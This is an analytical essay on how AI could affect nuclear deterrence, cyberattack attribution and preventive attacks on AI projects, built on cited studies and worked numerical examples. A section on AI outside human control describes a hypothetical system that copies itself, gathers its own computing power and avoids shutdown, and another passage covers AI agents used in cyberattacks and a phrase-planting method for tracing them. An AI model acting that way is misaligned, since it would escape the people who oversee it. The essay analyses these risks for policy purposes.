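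The attacker could also try to stop the victim's orders from getting through. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken command networks, and the hardest to assess. The American network includes more than 150 systems, among them satellites, radars, aircraft and underground command centres. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres down, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. A cyberattack might delay the victim long enough for the attacker to find more of its weapons. But the attacker would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and the victim could interpret any intrusion it discovered as the start of a nuclear attack.

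The attacker might deceive the people instead of the machines. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts, describes how false reports or faked voices could make a president doubt a real warning, or doubt that the armed forces would obey. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, so the pressure would fall on one person. The study also warns that attackers could use data from phones and social media to identify and manipulate large numbers of nuclear personnel.

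These methods would delay retaliation more reliably than they would prevent it. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Winter-Levy says it was designed to retaliate automatically, but Pimpale, citing an interview with a retired Soviet officer, reports that it only passed the decision to people in a bunker. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic system but judged the risk of accidental war too great.

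Goldstein and Salib expect countries to reconsider such ideas if AI seems likely to disable their arsenals. Leaders could allow more people to order a launch, or build systems that fire unless somebody regularly sends a coded message to stop them. A desperate government could even threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping the damage to the climate would harm everyone. Missile defences could not prevent this. These measures would make retaliation after a real attack more certain, but also make it far easier for an error or a rogue officer to start a nuclear war.

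### Missile defence against retaliation

Missile defence could make up for some failures in the first strike. In the earlier example of 200 independent targets, suppose that each holds one missile with one warhead, and that the attacker can reliably intercept up to five missiles. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 13 to 98 per cent. A surviving submarine would be a much bigger problem, since it could fire dozens of warheads.

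The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. If a submarine fired 40 warheads, the interceptors would stop roughly half. The table shows estimates of how many interceptors would be needed for a 90 per cent chance of stopping every warhead. The estimates assume that the interceptors fail independently, are all in range and cannot tell decoys from warheads. The last two columns use the current and future prices in Pimpale's longer essay, about $70 million and $3 million per interceptor.

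| Retaliation | Interceptors needed | Cost at $70 million each | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 warheads | 320 | $22 billion | $1 billion |
| 40 warheads, each with nine decoys | 3,200 | $224 billion | $10 billion |
| 1,000 warheads, each with nine decoys | 120,000 | $8.4 trillion | $360 billion |

Lower prices would matter against a weakened opponent. Pimpale concludes that a country with enough AI-assisted research could plausibly stop a few dozen warheads, but that stopping an intact arsenal "remains implausible". Interceptors with several kill vehicles (the parts that strike the warheads) could reduce the numbers in the table. Decoys could increase them, and they also undermine the assumption that interceptors fail independently, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool others of the same design.

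AI could learn to tell warheads from decoys, as Winter-Levy acknowledges. But it would need good data on the other side's decoys, and that side would try to hide or falsify that data during its missile tests. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the broader category of attacks that disrupt or manipulate military AI as a neglected influence on strategic stability.

Pimpale would add about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, at an estimated $20 billion, or $200,000 each, to hit missiles soon after launch, before they release decoys. But the interceptors would be constantly moving around the Earth, so most would be out of range when a submarine fired. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one in 500 were in range. The attacker would then have 200 available, and adding one more over the launch area would mean putting another 500 into orbit for $100 million. Comparing the price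 of one interceptor with the price of one missile therefore understates what the attacker would have to spend.

Winter-Levy mentions a far higher cost for missile defence: Americans have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. President Trump promised in May 2025 that the planned Golden Dome system would have a success rate "very close to 100 percent". Shaw and colleagues call this claim extraordinary, and note that Russia, China and North Korea may look for other ways to threaten the United States. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences.

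A large missile defence would also reveal the plan. Pimpale's surprise attack depends on catching submarines in port and launchers in their garrisons, but nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A rival watching them go up would have several years to disperse its launchers, send more submarines to sea and build more missiles. Pimpale acknowledges that missile defence fits badly with a secret attack, but hopes that the attacker, with better AI, could respond to each countermeasure faster than the victim could invent another.

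### Would a few surviving weapons be enough to deter?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe a disagreement over whether an attack that destroyed, say, 90 per cent of an arsenal would succeed. Most academic specialists think the attacker would still lose, because the remaining 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons could devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

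Both can be right, depending on what the attacker expects to happen if it does nothing. A government at peace has little to gain from a war in which it loses two cities, but one convinced that its enemy is about to launch may see that loss as the better outcome. AI that could destroy most of an arsenal would therefore be most dangerous in a severe crisis.

A government at peace would have to be very sure that a disarming strike would succeed. By George's formula, even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation deters it if the expected costs are 99 times the benefit. With 200 independent targets and no missile defence, it would need a 99.995 per cent chance of destroying each one to reduce the risk to 1 per cent. The view that even a vulnerable arsenal can deter is at the optimistic end of the debate, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*.

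A country whose nuclear weapons survive a first strike might still not use them. In the 1970s, some American critics of arms control worried that a Soviet attack could destroy most American land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts that American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy. The critics feared that a president would not order this, because the Soviet Union would have had enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. But to attack, Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country's survival on the president holding back.

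Countries with small arsenals have more reason to worry. An attacker would have fewer targets to hit, and these countries may not be able to afford submarines or large numbers of decoys. Ludvik observes that countries with small arsenals have always faced this danger. Stronger rivals have considered disarming them in several crises but have never done it, because of the risk of conventional war, alliances, geography and moral norms. AI could weaken some of these restraints while leaving others in place.

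Even a secure arsenal protects only what its owner would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country far ahead in AI could gain a great deal of power by winning proxy wars and other limited conflicts, without attempting a disarming strike.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An attacker can test many parts of a disarming strike separately, by firing missiles at practice silos, hunting its own submarines and measuring how often its interceptors hit. But it cannot test the whole strike on a real opponent, and even testing malware on the opponent's command network might look like the start of a war.

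Testing the parts well enough would also be hard. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying 200 independent targets, the attacker needs about a 99.95 per cent chance against each. To be 95 per cent confident of reaching that level, the attacker would need around 6,000 tests without a failure. Even those tests would reveal little about an error that affects many of the attacks at once, such as being fooled by a type of decoy that the attacker doesn't know exists.

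Tracking has a similar problem. An AI system might report the positions of ten submarines, and aircraft could confirm that all ten are real. That would show the system raises few false alarms, but the attacker still wouldn't know whether there was an eleventh. Spies might know how many submarines had left port, but a matching count would be reassuring only if the victim hadn't fed them false information.

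Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the claim and launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it. The United States held back even during its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs. Leaders could trust AI more as it succeeds in other fields, although that success would provide little evidence about an opponent's hidden decoys.

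### When AI advances faster than the defender

Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that very fast progress in AI or a slow response by a complacent government could leave an arsenal exposed for a while. But they expect that attackers would also need time after a technical breakthrough to test, plan and make political decisions.

Some advances would also be much easier to notice than others. Rivals can see new satellites, interceptors and fleets of underwater drones being built, and can begin to respond before they are finished. But if better AI let a country find mobile launchers in data it already collects, there might be nothing for a rival to see. This would expose only part of a large arsenal, since submarines would still be at sea, but it could be enough to make a disarming strike possible against a country that relies mainly on mobile launchers.

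## Can an attacker be deterred if it cannot be identified or punished?

A threat of retaliation deters only attackers who think the victim could identify them and who have something to lose. AI may make some attacks harder to trace, and it may give powerful weapons to groups with no territory or economy to threaten. Governments that plan a major attack will probably still have to fear retaliation, because even a small chance of being identified is a serious risk when the penalty is devastating. Smaller attacks are much harder to deter, and countries will have to rely mainly on defence against some attackers.

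A government can see the damage from an attack without knowing who caused it. Suppose malicious software shuts down a country's power grid. The government's missiles and submarines are unharmed, but it doesn't know whom to use them against.

### How likely does identification have to be?

The threat of punishment deters a rational attacker if

a × r × C > B

where a is the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker, r is the chance that it then retaliates, C is what the retaliation costs the attacker and B is the attacker's gain. Suppose B is 10, C is 100 and r is 0.5. Deterrence then works if a is above 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.2. So the victim can fail to identify the attacker almost four times out of five and still deter the attack.

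The required chance of identification varies enormously with the other values, all of which are invented here:

| Situation | B | C | r | a must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 20% |
| The victim is reluctant to retaliate | 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 50% |
| The victim imposes only mild penalties | 10 | 15 | 0.5 | No value is high enough |
| Mass killing, answered with devastating force | 50 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 1.25% |

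Much cyber-espionage fits the third row. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group of Chinese contractors whose employer's clients included China's security ministry and armed forces. The group operated from 2018 to 2026 and broke into American government laboratories. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains the group had used. Identifying the group sooner might have limited the damage, but losing a few domains is a minor penalty for eight years of spying.

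### The danger of punishing the wrong party

In 1998, hackers broke into American military networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

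Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, give this as an example of misidentification. They also describe attackers who encourage such mistakes. According to American officials, Russian military hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses so that North Korea would get the blame.

Punishing an innocent country is unjust and could start a war. It also gives governments less reason for restraint. Let w be the chance that the victim blames a government that has not attacked, for example after a false alarm. The condition then becomes

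(a − w) × r × C > B

In the first example, a 30 per cent chance of being identified would be enough to deter an attack. But if the victim would also blame the same government 15 per cent of the time when it had done nothing, attacking raises its risk of being blamed by only 15 percentage points, which is too little to deter it.

### When better detection backfires

Baliga and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically, with one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees an imperfect clue and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It can miss a real attack, react to one that never happened or blame the wrong attacker.

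In this model, attackers help one another without meaning to. If North Korea attacks more often, the victim suspects North Korea more after each attack and Russia less. Russia then risks less by attacking, so it attacks more often too. A government that concentrates on its one or two main rivals may therefore encourage others to attack, and those attacks in turn draw suspicion away from the main rivals.

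Better detection strengthens deterrence if the defender's clues about the culprit stay as good as before, but it can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit.

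At first, Iran misses a third of the attacks by each country. Clues that implicate Saudi Arabia are always right, and clues that implicate Israel are right 76 per cent of the time, so Iran acts on both. Iran then improves its detection enough to catch every Israeli attack, but those it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. The table shows the consequences step by step.

| Stage | Clues against Israel that are right | Clues against Saudi Arabia that are right | Israel attacks, given the chance | Saudi Arabia attacks, given the chance |
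|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 76% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Just after it | 76% | 38% | 80% | 50% |
| Saudi Arabia adjusts | 62% | 56% | 80% | 100% |
| Israel adjusts too | 67% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Once Iran can no longer trust the clues pointing to Saudi Arabia, it stops acting on them, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so the clues pointing to Israel also become too unreliable to act on. Iran now detects more attacks than before but deters none of them.

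The result depends on the numbers assumed. If Iran were willing to retaliate when it was 60 per cent sure who had attacked, it would still retaliate against Israel, and only Saudi Arabia would attack more often. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's detection is, which they may not.

AI could create a similar situation in cyberspace. Security software may detect many more intrusions, while attackers who all use the same public AI tools leave similar traces. Defenders would then know about more attacks without knowing whom to punish.

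Retaliating against every suspect would not solve the problem of unidentified attackers. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky advise governments to respond firmly when the evidence is good and to accept that they cannot deter every cyberattack. The United States, for example, did not retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s in which hackers stole helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says this was because the attackers were hard to identify. Investigators had traced the attacks to China, but hackers elsewhere could have been using Chinese computers.

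### Could AI make attribution impossible?

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos worry that AI could make confident attribution impossible. A country that attacks with nuclear weapons today cannot expect to go unidentified, because satellites detect missile launches and scientists can analyse the nuclear material. But AI might lead to weapons that are very difficult to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons. An attacker might also use AI to spread disinformation about who was responsible. Generous and colleagues present these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are.

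A slow-acting biological agent would be hard to trace because witnesses may have forgotten what they saw by the time people fall ill. The outbreak might also look natural, leaving the government unaware that it had been attacked. But the delay makes such a weapon a poor way to win a battle, and a contagious agent could spread to the attacker's own population.

There is more evidence about cyberattacks. In July 2026, an attacker used up to eight AI agents to map 21 Taiwanese government systems and steal more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days. According to Lee, the Israeli security firm that described the attack could not determine which AI model the attacker had used. Lee also complains that Chinese AI companies, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal use of their models, which deprives investigators of a source of evidence. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted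 cyberattack on government systems* reports that many people suspected China, but Taiwan did not name the country responsible. Taiwan may have lacked proof or had political reasons for keeping quiet.

Another attack in 2026 had a less obvious source. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected and contained an intrusion but could not tell from the traffic who was behind it. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity while testing one of its own agents. The two companies established what had happened only when their investigations connected, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026).

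Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace such agents. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it, then asks AI companies to search their logs for that phrase within a short period. A company that finds it can identify the customer account. A careful attacker could filter out odd phrases, so the researchers also tested subtler signals that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone.

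This should help against careless users and many criminals. It helps much less against governments, because it doesn't cover models that attackers run on their own computers and it depends on the AI company cooperating honestly. An account may also belong to someone whose password the attacker stole.

### How governments identify attackers

Investigators rarely rely on technical traces alone. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels: how the attackers got in, what kind of operation it was, and who ordered it and why. Malware analysts can often answer the first question, but the last also requires intelligence and knowledge of politics, and the answer is usually less certain. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree and note that governments put more effort into it when the damage is greater.

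The history of terrorism supports that last point. Lieber and Press studied a decade of attacks and found that victims identified the perpetrators of 40 per cent of attacks that killed four people or fewer and 73 per cent of those that killed more than 100, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The figure was 97 per cent for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally.

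The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a 2013 brief by Lieber and Press, attributes these successes mostly to phone intercepts, informants, tips from allies and routine police work. So even if a weapon left no physical trace, the people who built it, paid for it and ordered its use could still give themselves away. Even the 40 per cent figure is double the threshold in the first example.

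The comparison has limits. Many terrorists want the public to know who they are, whereas a government that attacks secretly does not. Lieber and Press were also writing about nuclear terrorism, where there are very few suspects. They say that, of the few countries that sponsor terrorism, only Pakistan has nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Many more countries can carry out a serious cyberattack. Even for nuclear terrorism, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) considered it uncertain whether attribution would deter attacks.

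A victim may also retaliate without being sure who was responsible. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* repeats a question from Lieber and Press about whether lingering doubts would really stop Israel from retaliating if Hezbollah bombed it and Israel suspected that Iran had supplied the weapons. Such doubts probably would not stop Israel. That prospect should worry guilty and innocent sponsors alike, and by the reasoning above, it weakens an innocent sponsor's incentive to stay innocent.

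Secrecy also limits what an attacker can gain. A government that wants a rival to give up a disputed island has to demand it, and the victim then knows whom to suspect. Anonymous attacks work better for theft, sabotage and weakening a rival before a war.

AI can help attackers pose as another group, but it can also help investigators identify them. A security executive quoted in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* expects AI to make false flags easier because it can imitate another group's style, language and choice of infrastructure, which used to take considerable expertise. Another executive says AI also helps defenders analyse traffic and recognise patterns.

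Investigators gain an advantage over time because they can keep the evidence and re-examine it with better tools. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will shorten how long governments can keep secrets, perhaps by inferring hidden facts from public ones. If it does, an attacker in 2027 would also have to hide from the AI of 2035. This would deter only governments that care about consequences years away. Pruet and colleagues also warn that AI may increase misattribution.

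### Small groups

AI could greatly increase the number of suspects. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that more people will be able to launch more cyberattacks for less money. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) argues that AI agents change cyberattacks mainly by relieving the shortage of expert hackers, which has so far kept most cyber operations from having broad and lasting effects.

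More suspects make the same evidence less convincing. Suppose a clue is ten times as likely to appear if country A carried out the attack as if any other suspect did. If there are three suspects, all equally likely before the clue is found, the probability that country A is guilty is 10/12, or 83 per cent. If there are thirty, it is 10/39, or 26 per cent. A government that needed to be 75 per cent sure before retaliating would do so with three suspects but not with thirty.

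Identifying a small group may not help much if it has no cities or industry to threaten. The prospect of prison may still deter some of its members, even if it does not deter their leaders. The group may also depend on suppliers, bankers or a host government that the victim can pressure. Some American writers on cyberwar have proposed holding governments responsible for every attack from their territory. That would encourage governments to police their hackers, but Baliga and colleagues warn that a server's location is weak evidence of who used it. Under such a rule, the United Arab Emirates might have been held responsible for what the three teenagers did in 1998.

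As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues saw no sign that AI enabled small groups to threaten a country's survival, but they thought this might reflect the technology of the time rather than a lasting limit. They said they had found no satisfactory answer to the problem.

### AI outside human control

An AI system that escaped human control might be even harder to deter. Generous and colleagues argue that such a system might not weigh potential losses or change its behaviour to avoid punishment. If it could copy itself and obtain its own computing power and energy, then sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have little effect.

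This doesn't follow for every uncontrolled AI. A system that pursues a goal could have reason to avoid being shut down, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. But threatening one copy may accomplish little if others carry on. The threat also has to depend on whether the AI attacks. If people intend to delete it as soon as they find it either way, then w is as high as a in the formula above, and the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

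Deterrence can still influence the people who build and run AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, distinguishes between finding the human responsible for an agent and identifying the AI itself as something with lasting, coherent goals. Finding the human is easier, and it is enough for fines or lawsuits that make developers more careful. In the Hugging Face case, there was a company to hold responsible. But penalties for developers cannot stop an AI that has already escaped. A government could also order an attack and falsely blame it on an uncontrolled AI.

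Generous and colleagues recommend monitoring for uncontrolled AI, studying it on computers with no outside connection, and preparing teams and equipment to respond. They also want more secrecy about how people would detect a hostile AI, because developers train models on public discussions of those methods.

### When defence can replace punishment

Defences work without the victim having to know who is attacking. Adding them to the first condition gives

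a × r × C + K > q × B

where K is the cost of carrying out the attack and q is its chance of success. Suppose the victim has only a 5 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, r is 0.5 and C is 100, so the expected punishment is 2.5. If K is 1 and B is 10, the attack stops being worthwhile when its chance of success falls below 35 per cent. Good defences can therefore make up for poor attribution.

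Resilience, the ability to keep working or recover quickly, reduces B instead. If a hospital can restore its computers from backups in an hour, an attacker gains little by shutting them down. Resilience matters most when attempts take so few resources that an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. Defenders can make that harder if they learn from each failed attempt or if the attacker loses access as a result.

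Both approaches work best when a single successful attack does limited harm. For biological threats, Generous and colleagues suggest something like civil defence, with medical countermeasures that a country can distribute quickly. Disease monitoring and vaccines help against both natural outbreaks and deliberate ones, whoever is responsible. But governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never happen.

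An attack that could kill millions before any countermeasure arrived would be the hardest to deal with, particularly if it left few clues. If attackers do not fear punishment, governments would have to stop people from making the weapon at all. Generous and colleagues mention safeguards in AI models and tighter controls on dangerous technology, but they call the safeguards brittle and note that freely available models are not far behind the best commercial ones.

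## How would states react if they believed such weapons were coming?

A government that expected a rival to gain an unstoppable weapon might attack the rival's AI projects, prepare to fire its own nuclear missiles sooner, or try to become harder to defeat. It would probably have to choose before anyone knew whether the weapon worked, so its choice could lead to war even if the rival never got such a weapon.

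### Why belief can be enough

A preventive attack aims to stop a threat before it develops. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, their main public justification was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. Inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND's Karl Mueller treats preventive attack as the main way that a race to build AGI could lead to war. The attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or researchers, using anything from missiles to covert sabotage. A state might attack because it was falling behind and feared for its survival, or because it already had AGI and wanted to keep its lead. Mueller thinks leaders' expectations about AGI matter more than how close it really is. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel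 an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. Their views on what China would gain by being first shaped how seriously they considered responses that could destabilise US-China relations. Participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their choices, so real leaders might be more cautious.

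### Gradual and sudden gains

Pruet and colleagues consider a simple scenario with two countries. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI projects or wait. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If the benefits arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse than attacking.

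Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the country that is behind would lose 10 if its rival's gains were gradual and 100 if they were sudden. Attacking would add a loss of 30, mostly from retaliation, and would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing the rival's gains.

| Rival's gains | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10 | 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 | Wait |
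| Sudden | 100 | 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 | Attack |

In general, attacking looks better when

c < s × L

where c is the cost of attacking, s is the chance that the attack succeeds and L is the loss the country expects if it waits.

Leaders won't know in advance whether gains will be sudden. In this example, they would attack if they put the chance of sudden gains above about 56 per cent. A government that raised its estimate from 50 to 60 per cent would switch from waiting to attacking, even if the rival's AI had not changed.

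Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to develop a response. In the formula, extra time reduces L.

Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrived very quickly, a rival might notice too late to do anything, and that if it arrived very slowly, nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The temptation to launch a preventive attack may therefore be strongest if the change takes months or a few years.

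Researchers disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which countries are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. Brundage replies, in effect, that haste makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which countries in a race have strong reasons to avoid.

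For now, leaders don't seem to expect a sudden shift in power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller writes that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic advance could change these views.

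### Horowitz on confidence and risk

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that countries take fewer risks with AI when they are more confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that expects its submarines to survive can take time to check a warning, but one that fears losing all its nuclear forces in the first half-hour has more reason to automate its warning system, or to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers and submarines that can stay out for months.

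Horowitz thinks this may explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the most important nuclear systems, while Russia has been interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons. North Korea and Pakistan might be even more tempted. Authoritarian governments have an extra motive because they may trust machines more than their own soldiers.

On this account, fear of a rival's AI could lead a country to misuse its own. A government that believed AI would soon expose its submarines would lose the confidence that had kept it cautious, even if it was wrong.

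Beliefs about a country's own technology matter too. Horowitz describes three stages that a new technology often goes through:

- People trust it too much. In 2003 American Patriot crews relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and shot them down.
- People trust it too little. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loaders were ready.
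- People learn what it can and cannot do.

Horowitz considers the period of excessive trust the most dangerous for nuclear stability. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported an incoming American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more might have reported an attack.

Hype about AI could worsen both problems by persuading a government that a rival's AI is about to disarm it and that its own AI is reliable enough to watch for the attack.

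Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet, because armed forces have only begun to consider AI for nuclear systems. Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons could have other causes, such as a desire to get around American missile defences. There are also reasons for optimism. Military leaders want nuclear weapons that work and dislike giving up control of them. Reliable AI might even detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think.

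### Larger arsenals and faster launches

Even Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, accepts that advances in missile defence or targeting could lead countries to build more nuclear weapons and control them in riskier ways. Russia reacted like this in 2018, when President Putin presented several new weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as an answer to American missile defences, although those defences could not have stopped a large Russian attack.

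Building more weapons makes it harder to destroy them all. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 independent targets had a 13 per cent chance of destroying all of them. With 400 targets, that chance would fall to 2 per cent. The extra weapons would help much less if the attacker found one way to locate them all. They might also make things worse, since a rival cannot be sure whether they are for retaliation or for a first strike. But Horowitz suggests that larger arsenals could reduce the need for more dangerous uses of AI.

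Launching on warning is more dangerous because a false alarm could then start a war. Horowitz expects AI-driven conventional warfare to push countries towards launching on warning if they fear they could lose before making a considered decision. AI could also make false alarms more likely. Developers would have to train an AI warning system mostly on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from, and the system might misread something the simulations left out.

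Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance each year of a convincing false alarm. The table shows how the risk of accidental war depends on how the country responds.

| Response to the alarm | Chance that a false alarm leads to a launch | Risk per year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for actual explosions | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Launch on warning, with time to check | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
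| Launch on warning in a hurry | 10% | 1% | 39% |
| Launch mostly by machine | 50% | 5% | 92% |

These percentages are invented, but they show how a small annual risk accumulates. A country that switches from waiting to launching in a hurry adds one percentage point a year to the risk of nuclear war. If an accidental war and a disarming strike would be equally bad, the switch makes sense only if it cuts the yearly risk of a disarming strike by more than one point. The switch has no benefit if the feared weapon doesn't exist.

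Giving more commanders the authority to launch adds another risk, because any of them could launch by mistake or without good reason. If each of ten commanders has a one in a thousand chance of doing so each year, the combined risk is about 1 per cent a year. These dangers can also spread between countries, because a rival that knows it faces nervous commanders and hasty launch procedures may decide it has to be ready to fire quickly too.

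### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country that tried to achieve sole dominance in AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might first secretly corrupt the training of a new model and, if that failed, then damage data centres. If every country expected this, none would try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation is already developing and that governments should try to make it more stable.

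Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each one is:

- China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States developed superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks (60 per cent).
- If so, the United States would back down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities, which are one researcher's guesses, gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI down substantially. They also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, in which case the strategy would have produced a confrontation between nuclear powers instead of preventing one.

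Mazarr doubts the threat would be believable. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country. They would also struggle to know when to attack, because AI advances in many small steps. A country that expected sabotage might speed up its AI work to finish before its rivals acted.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including that an attack is unmistakable, the attacker is known and forces survive to retaliate. AI projects meet few of them. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one serving ordinary customers, and a failed training run could be the result of sabotage or a programming mistake.

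Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, yet it still holds back. Delaney adds that China could begin with cyberattacks and escalate slowly, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate, and that AI companies do most of their computing in a fairly small number of large sites, which are easy to damage. In AI Frontiers, defenders of MAIM replied to critics that building superintelligence gives countries reasons for conflict whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

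That last reply is fair, but it does not show that MAIM would reduce the danger. Mazarr's best objection is that MAIM differs from Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable when neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM would require both sides to stay ready to strike first, based on uncertain intelligence about what was happening inside the other's computers.

### Riding out an attack

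Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out, and to give leaders as many options as possible afterwards. It does not try to win the race or slow it down.

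Both measures reduce the incentive to attack in the earlier example. If the leading country protects its data centres so well that an attack has only a 25 per cent chance of success, the other country's expected loss is 105 if it attacks (30 + 0.75 × 100) and 100 if it waits. If the country that is behind instead develops countermeasures that cut its loss from the leader's sudden gains to 50, its expected loss is 55 if it attacks and 50 if it waits.

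Each country can protect only its own data centres. If the United States defended its data centres, a Chinese attack would be less likely to succeed, but China would still expect to lose as much by waiting. China's fears might even increase, because the United States could then race ahead in AI more safely. Defending data centres would therefore be most stabilising if both countries did it, or if the country leading in AI also found a way to reassure the other.

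Mueller explains why defence is difficult in practice. A government has to pay for most defences in advance, while a threat costs little unless someone carries it out. The government also has a great deal to protect, and an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Protection could also slow AI research, a serious drawback for a country that thinks it is in a race.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar but puts more emphasis on reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence on each other's progress, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If it doesn't, a country could fall decisively behind before its resilience programme is ready.

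### Keeping several ways to retaliate

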